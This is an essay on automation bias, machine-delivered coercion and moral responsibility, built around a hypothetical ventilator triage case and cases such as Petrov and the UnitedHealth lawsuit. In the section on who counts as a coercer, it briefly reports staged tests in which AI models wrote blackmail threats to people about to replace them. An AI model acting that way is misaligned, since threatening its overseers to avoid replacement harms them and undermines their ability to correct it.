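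Both require that she could have recognised the contrary evidence with reasonable effort, given her training. If nobody has told her about the machine in the operating theatre, she is uninformed rather than biased. People who have no time to check aren't biased either, so Jovchevski and colleagues don't count as bias the cases in which people reportedly approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli military system, within seconds.

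They cite an experiment with 120 final-year medical students as an example of weak bias. In simple prescribing tasks, incorrect computer advice raised errors of commission by 65.8% compared with having no advice, partly because the students checked less. For strong bias, they cite Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own figure with the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times.

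On this account, weak bias is wrong because it is negligent. The doctor doesn't intend to harm A, but she owes him more care than she took. Jovchevski and colleagues find strong bias more troubling and have two objections to it.

The first is that it interferes with the person's autonomy. They imagine a radiologist who sees an irregular lump in the lung of a heavy smoker, knows that both are warning signs, and still discharges the patient, against his own judgement, because the software has classified the lump as benign. They concede that this doesn't apply to someone who is unsure and reasonably trusts the system more than himself. But if he keeps abandoning correct judgements for incorrect advice and never trusts the system any less, they doubt that he can still revise his beliefs. Institutions can contribute to this by making doctors write a long justification every time they disagree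 with the system, until they no longer feel entitled to decide.

The second objection concerns the patient. People keep a human in charge of life-and-death decisions so that somebody will judge the particular case. Telling A's family that "there was evidence that the system was wrong, but it has usually been reliable" gives them a reason for trusting the software but almost no reason for disconnecting A. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that a death caused in this way is morally more troubling than the same death caused by a machine with authority to act alone. That seems too strong, because a doctor who read the chart had at least some chance of saving A.

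Identifying strong bias by its results is also a problem, because an expert who defers to the AI doesn't know whether her case will be one of the 29 or one of the 38. As with the targeting system, always deferring can be the most accurate policy even though it is sometimes wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure of herself the person is. This definition is reasonable, but it applies to a habit of deferring, and a single wrong answer can't show that the habit is bad. They accept that deferring can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people. Their objections are therefore strongest when the person has seen something like Meehl's broken leg.

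People sometimes seem to follow AI advice against their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a trust game from 2024 in which players first judged from a partner's record whether he would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled "AI" encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

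### Rejecting a machine that is right

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants could tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's.

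Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good AI model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. Some doctors may have rejected correct answers, but others may have asked poor questions.

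Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for both kinds of mistake in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

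Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers less often than the comparison group. Their rate was 8.5% when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the comparison group's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that their training may be the reason.

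Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The cadets also took part three years later, when many more people had used AI.

In both groups, it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a willingness to take anybody's advice when unsure, although the trust game results suggest otherwise.

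### What pushes people each way

People seem to override a machine more readily when they can check its answer themselves. The Australian cadets could see the rifle, whereas Holbrook's volunteers had only a fading memory of a symbol. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

People's experience with a machine also affects whether they override it. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. So improving a system can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Seeing a machine make a mistake often makes people less willing to rely on it, as it did for Dietvorst's participants and the Australian cadets. But this isn't dependable protection, since the evacuees who had seen the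 robot fail still followed it into the smoke.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that people tend to be more biased toward following a system when it recommends an action than when it only supports their own analysis. This might help explain the results of the two trials with doctors. Those in Pakistan received a finished recommendation and followed its errors, while those in the 2024 trial had to query the model themselves and gained almost nothing from it.

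The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In Rosbach's study, pathologists gave up correct estimates for the machine's incorrect ones about as often with a time limit as without one, but the resulting errors were larger with the limit. The study was small, and the pathologists weren't watching a patient deteriorate. A heavy workload encourages people to rely on the machine, though reviewers have also found automation bias in people with only one task.

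Confidence helps people resist bad advice only if it is justified. Holbrook's more confident volunteers resisted it, but the Australian cadets were overwhelmingly confident even when they had made the wrong decision. Professional experience helped Dratsch's radiologists, but in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem when the automation gave no alert.

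In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, making people answer for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error. But if a hospital investigates only the doctors who override the software, accountability will push doctors towards following it.

Most of these conditions count against the doctor in the ventilator case. She can't verify the 4% in 15 minutes, the screen recommends a specific action, and she has probably never seen the software make a mistake about a patient like A, because those patients die once doctors withdraw support.

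### Petrov and the Patriot crews

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new and he didn't trust it, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted he hadn't been certain. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' sensors.

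Twenty years later, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to the British inquiry into the first incident, the software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Investigators later found, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, that operators had followed the automated classification although they had noticed that some of the displays were wrong. That would be strong automation bias, unless a minute was too short to act on what they had noticed.

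Petrov's situation was easier than the Patriot crew's in some respects, so the different outcomes don't necessarily mean that he had better judgement. He had a second source of evidence in the ground radar, and he knew roughly what a real attack would look like. His job was to report the warning, and someone else would have had to order a launch. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming towards them, so waiting for more information might have killed them.

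The opposite error occurred in a third case, in 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

| | People followed the machine | People overrode the machine |
|---|---|---|
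| Machine right | Patriot crews who shot down Iraqi missiles in 2003 | USS *Vincennes*, 1988 |
| Machine wrong | Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 | Petrov, 1983 |

The success rate of overrides is the number of correct overrides divided by the number of all overrides. Petrov's case adds one to both numbers. The Patriot shootings add nothing to either, because the crews didn't override anything. They show only that following a machine can kill people. We also know about these cases because they were dramatic. An operator who dismisses a false alarm on an ordinary night, or who wrongly ignores a warning but causes no harm, is unlikely to become famous.

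Petrov's success is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union or Russia, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time. Petrov had good reasons, but we can't distinguish him from that officer by the outcome alone.

Experiments also can't supply a general success rate, because the researchers decide how often the adviser is wrong. In Holbrook's first experiment, a person who never gave in would have been right about 72% of the time. Never giving in would usually be a mistake for the operator working with the far more accurate targeting system.

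The bail study comes closer to measuring a success rate because it examined judges' overrides in general, not just the famous ones. A hospital could similarly record each time a doctor refuses the software's advice to withdraw life support, and whether the patient survives with continued treatment. It could then count how often refusing saved someone, but not how many patients died because a doctor wrongly agreed with the software.

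## Can a machine coerce, and does coercion excuse?

The people who gave in to a wrong machine in those experiments could nearly all have refused without any penalty. The doctor in the ventilator case might not be so free. If she disconnects A and an inquiry asks her why, she may say that she had no choice. She could say this in at least four situations, which might feel much the same to her during the countdown:

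- An attacker has taken control of the ward's ventilators. A message on the screen demands that she disconnect A, or he will switch off all the others.
- The screen shows two buttons and leaves out hand ventilation and the machine in the operating theatre.
- The hospital disciplines doctors who go against the software's recommendation or let the countdown run out.
- The screen is accurate and complete. Somebody has just checked every ward and every nearby hospital, and only one of the two patients can be ventilated.

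Coercion means getting someone to act by making the alternatives unacceptable, typically by a threat. The attacker is clearly attempting it. Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions, so whether the hospital that disciplines its doctors is coercing them depends on which account is right.

### Threats, warnings and offers

Most of the modern discussion starts from an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing something if and only if:

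1. P aims to keep Q from doing it.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q doesn't do it.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

The attacker meets all six conditions if the doctor disconnects A to save the other patients. If she refuses, he has only attempted coercion. The two-button screen doesn't meet the third condition. It conveys that B will die if A stays on the ventilator, but B would die of her illness, not from anything the software did. So on Nozick's account the screen doesn't coerce the doctor, whether or not software can have aims.

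"One more step and you're dead" is a threat if the speaker has a gun, and a warning if he has noticed a loose rock above your head. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, explains that someone who makes a threat plans the bad consequence partly to make it worse for you to refuse, whereas nobody put the rock there for that purpose.

In Nozick's harder examples, an employer announces that he will close his business if the workers vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to deter them, and warning them if he would close anyway and only wants them to know. The case is less clear if he would close anyway but announces it because he hopes to change their votes. A hospital could be in that position if B really has only 15 minutes, but managers chose a flashing red countdown because it makes doctors more compliant.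 This still looks like a warning, since the managers didn't create the time limit. If B could wait 40 minutes, the countdown would be a false warning, which the encyclopedia suggests violates autonomy but differs from coercion.

Threats also have to be distinguished from offers. A threat is a proposal to make you worse off if you don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make you better off if you do. Which one a proposal is depends on the point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one day to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen, and most people would agree that the owner is coercing the slave.

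The two baselines could also differ for the doctor. Suppose the manufacturer of the operating theatre's ventilator has locked it remotely, and a message on the machine demands three times the usual fee to unlock it. If such locks are normal, the company is offering to save B. If the hospital owns the machine and the company had no right to lock it, the company is threatening to let her die. David Zimmerman would call the proposal coercive even if it is an offer, because the company is actively keeping the hospital from something better. In either case, the company would be the coercer, although the doctor sees only a message from a machine.

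### Wrongful proposals and reasonable alternatives

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion uses two tests. The person making the proposal must be threatening to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights. The recipient must also have no reasonable choice except to give in. A threatened beating might meet the second test if the demand is to sign a contract, but it's doubtful that it would if the demand is to commit murder.

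The attacker's proposal is plainly wrongful. It is harder to say whether the doctor has a reasonable alternative, because that depends on whether she may kill one patient to protect the rest. She therefore can't show that disconnecting A was permissible by saying that the attacker coerced her. On Wertheimer's account, we would need to know whether she was entitled to give in before we could say that he coerced her.

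The tests are more useful for judging the hospital's penalties. *Coercion*, Kiener's article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts a boss who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" with one who demands sex under the same threat. On accounts like Wertheimer's, only the second boss coerces the employee. A hospital may be entitled to discipline a doctor who carelessly ignores a well-tested procedure, but it isn't entitled to use the same penalty to make her withdraw treatment that A has a right to keep.

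Kiener also describes the opposing view, that we can identify coercion without making any moral judgement. A police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing a suspect, even if he is right to do so. But this view, as its supporters often admit, can't directly explain when coercion excuses wrongdoing.

### Pressure on the will

In a 1973 essay, Harry Frankfurt focused more on the mind of the person being threatened. *Coercion* (2026), a handout about the essay from the same course, explains that someone who hands over his wallet because it is the sensible thing to do has still made a choice and remains responsible for it. Frankfurt thinks a threat coerces only if it arouses a desire that the victim can't resist and doesn't want to be moved by. His example is a man so terrified of bees that he will do anything to avoid a sting, even though he knows the sting would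 be the lesser evil.

By this standard, an attacker would not have coerced a doctor who calmly weighed his threat and gave in. But a doctor who panicked at the countdown might lose control of her decision even if nobody had threatened her. Frankfurt compares two travellers at a fork in the road. One goes right because a man on the hillside will start an avalanche if the traveller goes left. The other goes right because he can see that natural conditions will cause an avalanche on the left. Frankfurt sees no reason to think either traveller acts more freely.

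If he is right, a machine can take away someone's freedom without having any intentions. But his standard is very demanding, and few other philosophers think coercion requires an overwhelmed will. His standard would also exclude many of the doctors who feel the pressure most. A doctor who can't bear to let B die may be unable to resist her desire to save B, but she probably doesn't wish she were without it.

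The three accounts classify the doctor's four situations differently:

| Situation | Nozick | Wertheimer | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's threat | Coercion, if she gives in because of it | Coercion, if she also had no reasonable alternative | Coercion only if an irresistible, unwanted desire moves her |
| Options left out | A misleading warning | No proposal to wrong her, so no coercion | No threat, though panic could still make her unfree |
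| Hospital's penalty | Coercion, if it exists to deter refusal and she gives in because of it | Depends on whether the penalty or demand is wrongful, and on her alternatives | Coercion only if an irresistible, unwanted desire moves her |
| Real scarcity | An accurate warning | No coercion | No threat, though panic could still make her unfree |

Stephen White's *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) suggests a difference between a doctor who has to choose between two patients and one with a gun to her head, even though they are under equal pressure. This may answer the worry that the last row is too quick. White objects to coercion because it gets a person to pursue an end she sees no independent reason to pursue. The attacker wants A disconnected, and the doctor has no reason of her own to want that. When the shortage is real, she is in a terrible position, but nobody is using her, and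 she is trying to save B, which she has reason to do anyway.

A shortage can still be somebody's fault. If the hospital sold half its ventilators last year to save money, B's family have a serious complaint against it. But the managers didn't sell them to make this doctor disconnect A.

### Who is the coercer?

According to Kiener, almost all theorists assume that coercion must come from a person or a group of people, not from circumstances. The attacker clearly meets this condition. The software is his weapon, and it does not coerce the doctor, just as a robber's gun does not coerce a passer-by.

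It's harder to say whether there is coercion when the system produces the threat itself. In staged tests, AI models have written blackmail threats to people who were about to replace them. On Nozick's account, whether such a system can coerce anyone depends on whether it has aims. One could argue that it does if it reliably selects whatever message will get people to comply, and changes the message when they don't. Others might reply that aims require beliefs and desires of a kind that software lacks. Wertheimer's account also raises the question of whether a system can wrong anyone, since we don't normally say that a falling rock has violated our rights.

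Scott Anderson thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to the coercer's power. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he objects that Nozick's conditions on the coercer could fit a man with a gun and a child with a water pistol equally well. Coercers usually have to take steps to acquire their power, such as buying a weapon and letting people know they have it, or they exploit the reputation of others who have.

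This is a helpful way to look at software, because its power is easier to inspect than its intentions. A program can carry out a threat against A if it controls the ventilators, but not if it only displays survival estimates. But Anderson also holds that the potential for coercion requires someone with the necessary intentions as well as the power, so giving the software control of the ventilators wouldn't be enough on its own.

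The people who deploy a system do have intentions. If a hospital's managers set up the penalties to stop doctors from refusing, the managers may be the coercers, even if only a screen delivers their message. If a system starts making threats that its deployer neither wanted nor expected, the deployer may be negligent, but negligence isn't coercion. The doctor could then face the same pressure a blackmailer would put on her, though no person intended it.

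### When the screen leaves something out

In Joel Feinberg's account of coercion, the coercer takes control of the victim's options so that she can't both refuse the demand and escape the penalty. A robber, for example, makes sure that his victim can't keep both her money and her life. The equivalent in the ventilator case would be keeping A on the ventilator and B alive by some other means. The screen doesn't prevent this, because the nurse could still ventilate B by hand, and the doctor would only have to ask her.

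This is closer to manipulation than to coercion. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Someone who is being coerced knows it and can decide whether to give in, while someone who is being manipulated thinks she is deciding for herself. A doctor facing the attacker knows he has left her two bad options, but a doctor facing the two buttons may never realise there was a third option.

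Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as intentional, so whether the doctor was manipulated depends on why the option was missing. If a manager removed hand ventilation from the list because it ties up a nurse, knowing that doctors under time pressure rarely look beyond the screen, that would be manipulation. If a clerk forgot to enter the operating theatre's machine in the database, nobody has manipulated the doctor, although somebody may have been careless. The doctor can't tell from the screen which of these happened, and A dies in both cases.

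It does affect whom she can blame. It also changes her defence, because "I didn't know there was another way" is a plea of ignorance. The inquiry would need to ask whether she could reasonably have found out about one in 15 minutes, not whether the pressure was too great to resist.

### Predictions as commands

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in her 2026 book *Prophecy* that predictions about people can function as orders. In a podcast conversation about the book, also titled *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she says that predictions sound like descriptions of the world but, at least in public life and politics, are more often "power plays in disguise". One of her examples is a technology executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything. He has a product to sell, and if people believe him, they will buy it and make his prediction true.

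Véliz also says that ancient Rome made it illegal to predict a person's death, because people noticed that the person was often murdered afterward. She borrows Hannah Arendt's example of a murderer who predicts that his victim will be dead tomorrow. Debating the accuracy of this forecast would be absurd when you could rescue the victim. She recommends treating predictions as invitations to defiance.

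This is good advice for a doctor whose screen displays "you will withdraw", but it would be dangerous as a general rule because many predictions only inform. A forecast of rain isn't an order to carry an umbrella, and a doctor who tells a patient that she has six months to live is usually trying to help her plan. Véliz partly agrees. She checks the weather forecast, and she thinks predictions about populations are important for public health and supply chains. She objects mainly to predictions about individuals that decide what happens to them, such as whether they get a job. The 4% figure for A is one of these, but if A really is beyond help, B could die because the doctor defied it.

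American labour law draws a similar line between an employer's predictions and threats. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer may tell workers what he expects a union to do to the company. The prediction must be based on objective fact and concern either probable consequences beyond his control or a decision he has already made to close. The statement becomes a threat if he implies that he might act on his own initiative for reasons unrelated to economic necessity, a rule the Ninth Circuit repeated in *National Labor Relations Board v. Lenkurt Electric Company, Inc* (1971).

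In *National Labor Relations Board v. C. J. Pearson Co* (1969), the First Circuit read the Gissel decision as identifying two ways an employer's prediction can be improper. The employer may hint at harm he would inflict himself, or he may describe something outside his control as likely without objective evidence that it is. The court called this second kind an improper threat too, even though it involves no retaliation. Pearson, the employer, had phrased his predictions as questions, but the court still upheld the labour board's finding against him.

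These rules protect workers before a vote and don't apply to hospitals, but they offer a better test than defiance. The doctor could ask what evidence supports "let B die", and whether B's death is really beyond the hospital's control. The button fails both parts of this test if nobody has checked whether a nurse is free to ventilate by hand. If somebody has checked and no nurse or machine is available, the button passes, and the doctor has no reason to resent the message.

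### Staff held to a forecast

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth concerns a forecast that staff allegedly had to follow. The tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care they should need after leaving hospital. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers, internal documents from the subsidiary that built the tool set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of its estimates. For a single patient with an estimate of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

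If the allegation is true, the tool's accuracy means very little, because employees who have to end care when the estimate runs out will produce lengths of stay that match it, whatever patients need. The penalty also fits Nozick's idea of a threat, because the company would have imposed it to make disagreement less attractive. On Wertheimer's view, whether it is coercion depends on whether the company was entitled to make this demand and whether the staff had a reasonable alternative. Answering the second question means weighing two serious harms, the loss of a job and the end of care for someone who can't yet walk.

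The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only appealed denials, though people often quote it as the error rate for all denials. If 100,000 patients had their care cut off, 200 would appeal and 180 would win, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrongly denied. Those who appeal may well have the strongest cases.

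UnitedHealthcare denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, saying that only medical directors do and that staff use the tool to suggest care and help families plan (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). This doesn't answer the allegation about the 1% target, because a company can have a person make every decision and still leave that person little freedom to disagree.

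In February 2025, the judge ruled that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built the tool and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors. Over the summer, the case moved towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a class of patients. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

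### Justification, excuse and reduced blame

Suppose one of these pressures did make the doctor disconnect A. She might defend herself in three ways. She has a justification if disconnecting him was at least permissible in the circumstances. She has an excuse if it was wrong but she isn't to blame for it, for example because terror left her unable to do anything else. Or she may be to blame, but less than someone who did the same thing under no pressure.

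If she was justified, another doctor in her position could do the same, but if she has only an excuse, that doctor should try not to.

The Stanford encyclopedia points out that most people can think clearly enough under a threat to decide what to do, so their defence usually has to be that giving in was justified. The strength of the threat isn't a sufficient defence. Kiener imagines someone who kills a person because he has been threatened with a broken window. The threat is wrongful and may be effective, but it barely reduces his blame. The difficulty of resisting isn't a sufficient defence either, since some people find money as hard to resist as others find a threat of death.

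Another reason to be careful about excusing people who give in to threats is that coercers respond to incentives. If everybody knows that a doctor who obeys an attacker will escape blame, threatening doctors becomes more effective, whereas forgiving people who run from an avalanche doesn't make avalanches more likely. By this reasoning, a hospital's penalties are more like the attacker's threats than the avalanche. If doctors can always excuse themselves by pointing to the penalties, and nobody blames the managers who imposed them, the managers have a reason to keep them. It would be better to hold the managers responsible for the penalties than to demand heroism from each doctor.

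### Duress in law

Duress is the legal defence of having acted under a threat of death or serious injury. English law allows it for most crimes but not for murder. The House of Lords confirmed this in *R v Howe* in 1987 and held that the rule also covers people who only help with a murder. The defendants, two young men who had taken part in killings, said they had feared that a violent older man would otherwise kill them. The judges relied partly on *Dudley and Stephens*, the Victorian case of the shipwrecked sailors who killed a cabin boy for food. Lord Hailsham refused to accept that an ordinary person is incapable of heroism when asked to take an innocent life to save his own.

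The obvious objection is that the law then punishes people for failing to do what most of us would also fail to do. In England, the judge can vary the minimum term but can't fully reflect their reduced blame in the sentence, because murder carries a mandatory life sentence.

English courts also recognise "duress of circumstances", in which someone breaks the law because of a danger, but nobody has demanded that they do so. They have allowed this defence, for example, to drivers escaping an attack. So whether there is a coercer matters less in English law than it does to most philosophers. A doctor could point to the danger to B, because the defence covers threats to somebody for whose safety she is reasonably responsible. But this defence is also unavailable for murder, so it wouldn't help her if disconnecting A counted as murder.

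International judges have split on the same question. Dražen Erdemović was a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army when his unit shot about 1,200 Muslim men and boys at a farm near Pilica in July 1995. He said he had refused at first, and that his superiors told him to hand over his rifle and join the line of victims if he felt sorry for them. He estimated that he killed about 70 people. In October 1997, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled three to two that duress can't be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. Erdemović was originally sentenced to ten years, and after a new plea he received five.

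Antonio Cassese, one of the two dissenters, thought the defence should be available in exceptional cases. Usually, killing someone to save yourself is out of proportion to the threat. But if Erdemović had refused, the others would have shot the same victims and him as well. Cassese didn't think the law should require a sacrifice that saves nobody.

The 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, is closer to the dissent. Article 31 accepts duress as a defence and does not exclude killing. The defence requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the accused or someone else. The accused must act "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid the threat and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they are trying to avoid. The threat can come from other people or from circumstances beyond the accused's control, so a court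 would not need to decide whether a machine has intentions.

The court deals only with crimes such as genocide and war crimes, so the article has no bearing on the ward. It could matter to the operator of a targeting system who fires at civilians because a screen shows that his unit is about to come under attack. The difficulty would be showing that he acted "necessarily". If the screen left out a safe route of retreat, firing wasn't necessary, and he would have to argue that he had reasonably believed it was.

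### "I had no choice"

Many people would still say that the doctor can't be responsible for disconnecting A if she really couldn't have done anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this everyday defence to the principle that people are morally responsible only for acts they could have avoided. Frankfurt argued against the principle in his 1969 article *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*.

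Frankfurt starts with a man named Jones, who has decided to do something for his own reasons when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones is so terrified that he forgets his earlier decision and acts only out of fear, so he isn't responsible for the act. In another version, he would have given in to the threat, but it plays no part because he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible in that case as if nobody had threatened him.

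Someone might reply that Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt adds a man named Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were going to decide against it, Black would make him decide to do it, perhaps by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a suitably programmed machine could take Black's place, or even natural forces with no will or design.

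The doctor would be in Jones's position if a device in her brain were set to make her disconnect A, but she decided to disconnect A before it acted because she wanted B to have the ventilator. The device would not excuse her, because it would have had no effect on what she did.

Critics such as David Widerker have asked how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch beforehand. If the twitch guarantees the decision, then something had already settled what Jones would do, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided differently. Defenders have produced more elaborate examples, and philosophers still disagree about whether they succeed.

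Even if Frankfurt is right, coercion can still excuse. Holton's *Frankfurt I* gives Frankfurt's replacement for the old principle, which is that people aren't morally responsible for an act if they did it only because they couldn't have done otherwise. It's therefore worth asking a doctor who says the screen left her no choice whether that was her only reason for disconnecting A. If she would have disconnected A even with hand ventilation on the list, the missing button didn't lead her to do it and doesn't excuse her. If she pressed the button only because she thought there was no other way to save B, she has a much better defence, though strictly it's a plea of ignorance, because there was another way.

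### Acting under orders

People often say that they didn't feel responsible when they were following orders. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence of this beyond what people say afterwards. Volunteers sat in pairs, and one could earn a small payment by pressing a key to give the other a painful but harmless electric shock or to take money from her. Sometimes the volunteer with the key chose freely whether to do it, and sometimes an experimenter told her what to do. The pairs swapped roles, so everybody knew what it was like to be on the receiving end.

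Each key press produced a tone a fraction of a second later, and the volunteers estimated the delay. People tend to judge this delay as shorter when they act voluntarily, so researchers use the estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling the results of one's actions. When the volunteers were following orders, their estimates were longer and, in a second experiment, their brains responded less strongly to the tone.

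So "I was only following orders" may sometimes be an honest report of how it felt, but that doesn't make it an excuse. The volunteers could have refused, and a person can feel detached from a harm she knowingly causes. Researchers also disagree about how much these time estimates reveal about agency. Although the paper's title refers to coercion, the experimenter gave instructions without threatening anyone, so on Nozick's account he wasn't coercing the volunteers.

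The orders also came from a human being in the same room. A recommendation on a screen may or may not have the same effect, perhaps depending on whether the doctor takes it as advice or as an instruction. If the effect is the same, the weaker brain response is a practical worry, because a doctor who feels less connected to the result may be slower to notice that something has gone wrong. In 2020, Caspar and colleagues compared military groups and found that junior cadets and privates had a weak sense of agency even when they chose freely. Senior cadets, who had trained longer to be officers and take responsibility for others, had a stronger one.

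## May people be sacrificed because they will die anyway?

The doctor could also defend disconnecting A without claiming that she had no choice. She might say that A was going to die anyway, so she took nothing from him, and that B is alive as a result. Sailors, governments and surgeons have relied on versions of this argument, and courts in England and Germany have ruled on it.

### The doomed-anyway argument

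The full argument has five premises:

1. These people will die soon, whatever anyone does.
2. Killing them now, or withdrawing their treatment, will save others.
3. Nothing else will save the others.
4. People who will die soon anyway lose nothing that matters if they die now.
5. It is permissible to save lives in a way that costs nobody anything that matters.

So it is permissible to kill these people or withdraw their treatment.

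A machine's prediction is supposed to establish the first three premises, but the hospital's screen does this badly. The 60% estimate for B supports premise 2, but the 4% estimate for A contradicts premise 1, and the only evidence for premise 3 is the lack of other buttons. Premises 4 and 5 are moral claims, which survival data cannot establish.

There is also no need to kill someone who will die soon enough anyway. If A were going to die within ten minutes, the doctor could wait and still connect B in time. She has a reason to disconnect him only if he would otherwise live past B's 15-minute limit. So the argument normally applies to people who have some time left, and acting on it takes that time from them. They might lose a few minutes, like the passengers on a hijacked plane, or months, like a conjoined twin. Even an hour could matter to A, who might want to say goodbye to his daughter.

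Even if the victim loses nothing, premise 5 is open to doubt. Suppose a patient will die in an hour, and his organs will then be useless. A surgeon kills him now to transplant them into five people. Most people would call this murder, even if the patient was unconscious and would never have woken.

It's easy to confuse the doomed-anyway argument with a simpler one, that the doctor should do whatever saves the most people. The simpler argument doesn't require anyone to be doomed, so it supports giving B the ventilator even if A's chance of survival is 40%.

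### Jim and the captives

The British philosopher Bernard Williams describes a case in which the killing doesn't even shorten the victim's life in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. A man named Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives to discourage protests against the government. The captain offers, as a guest's privilege, to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim considers seizing a gun, but this would clearly get everyone killed. The captives beg him to accept the offer.

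They have good reason to. If Jim picks his victim at random, each captive's chance of surviving rises from zero to 95%.

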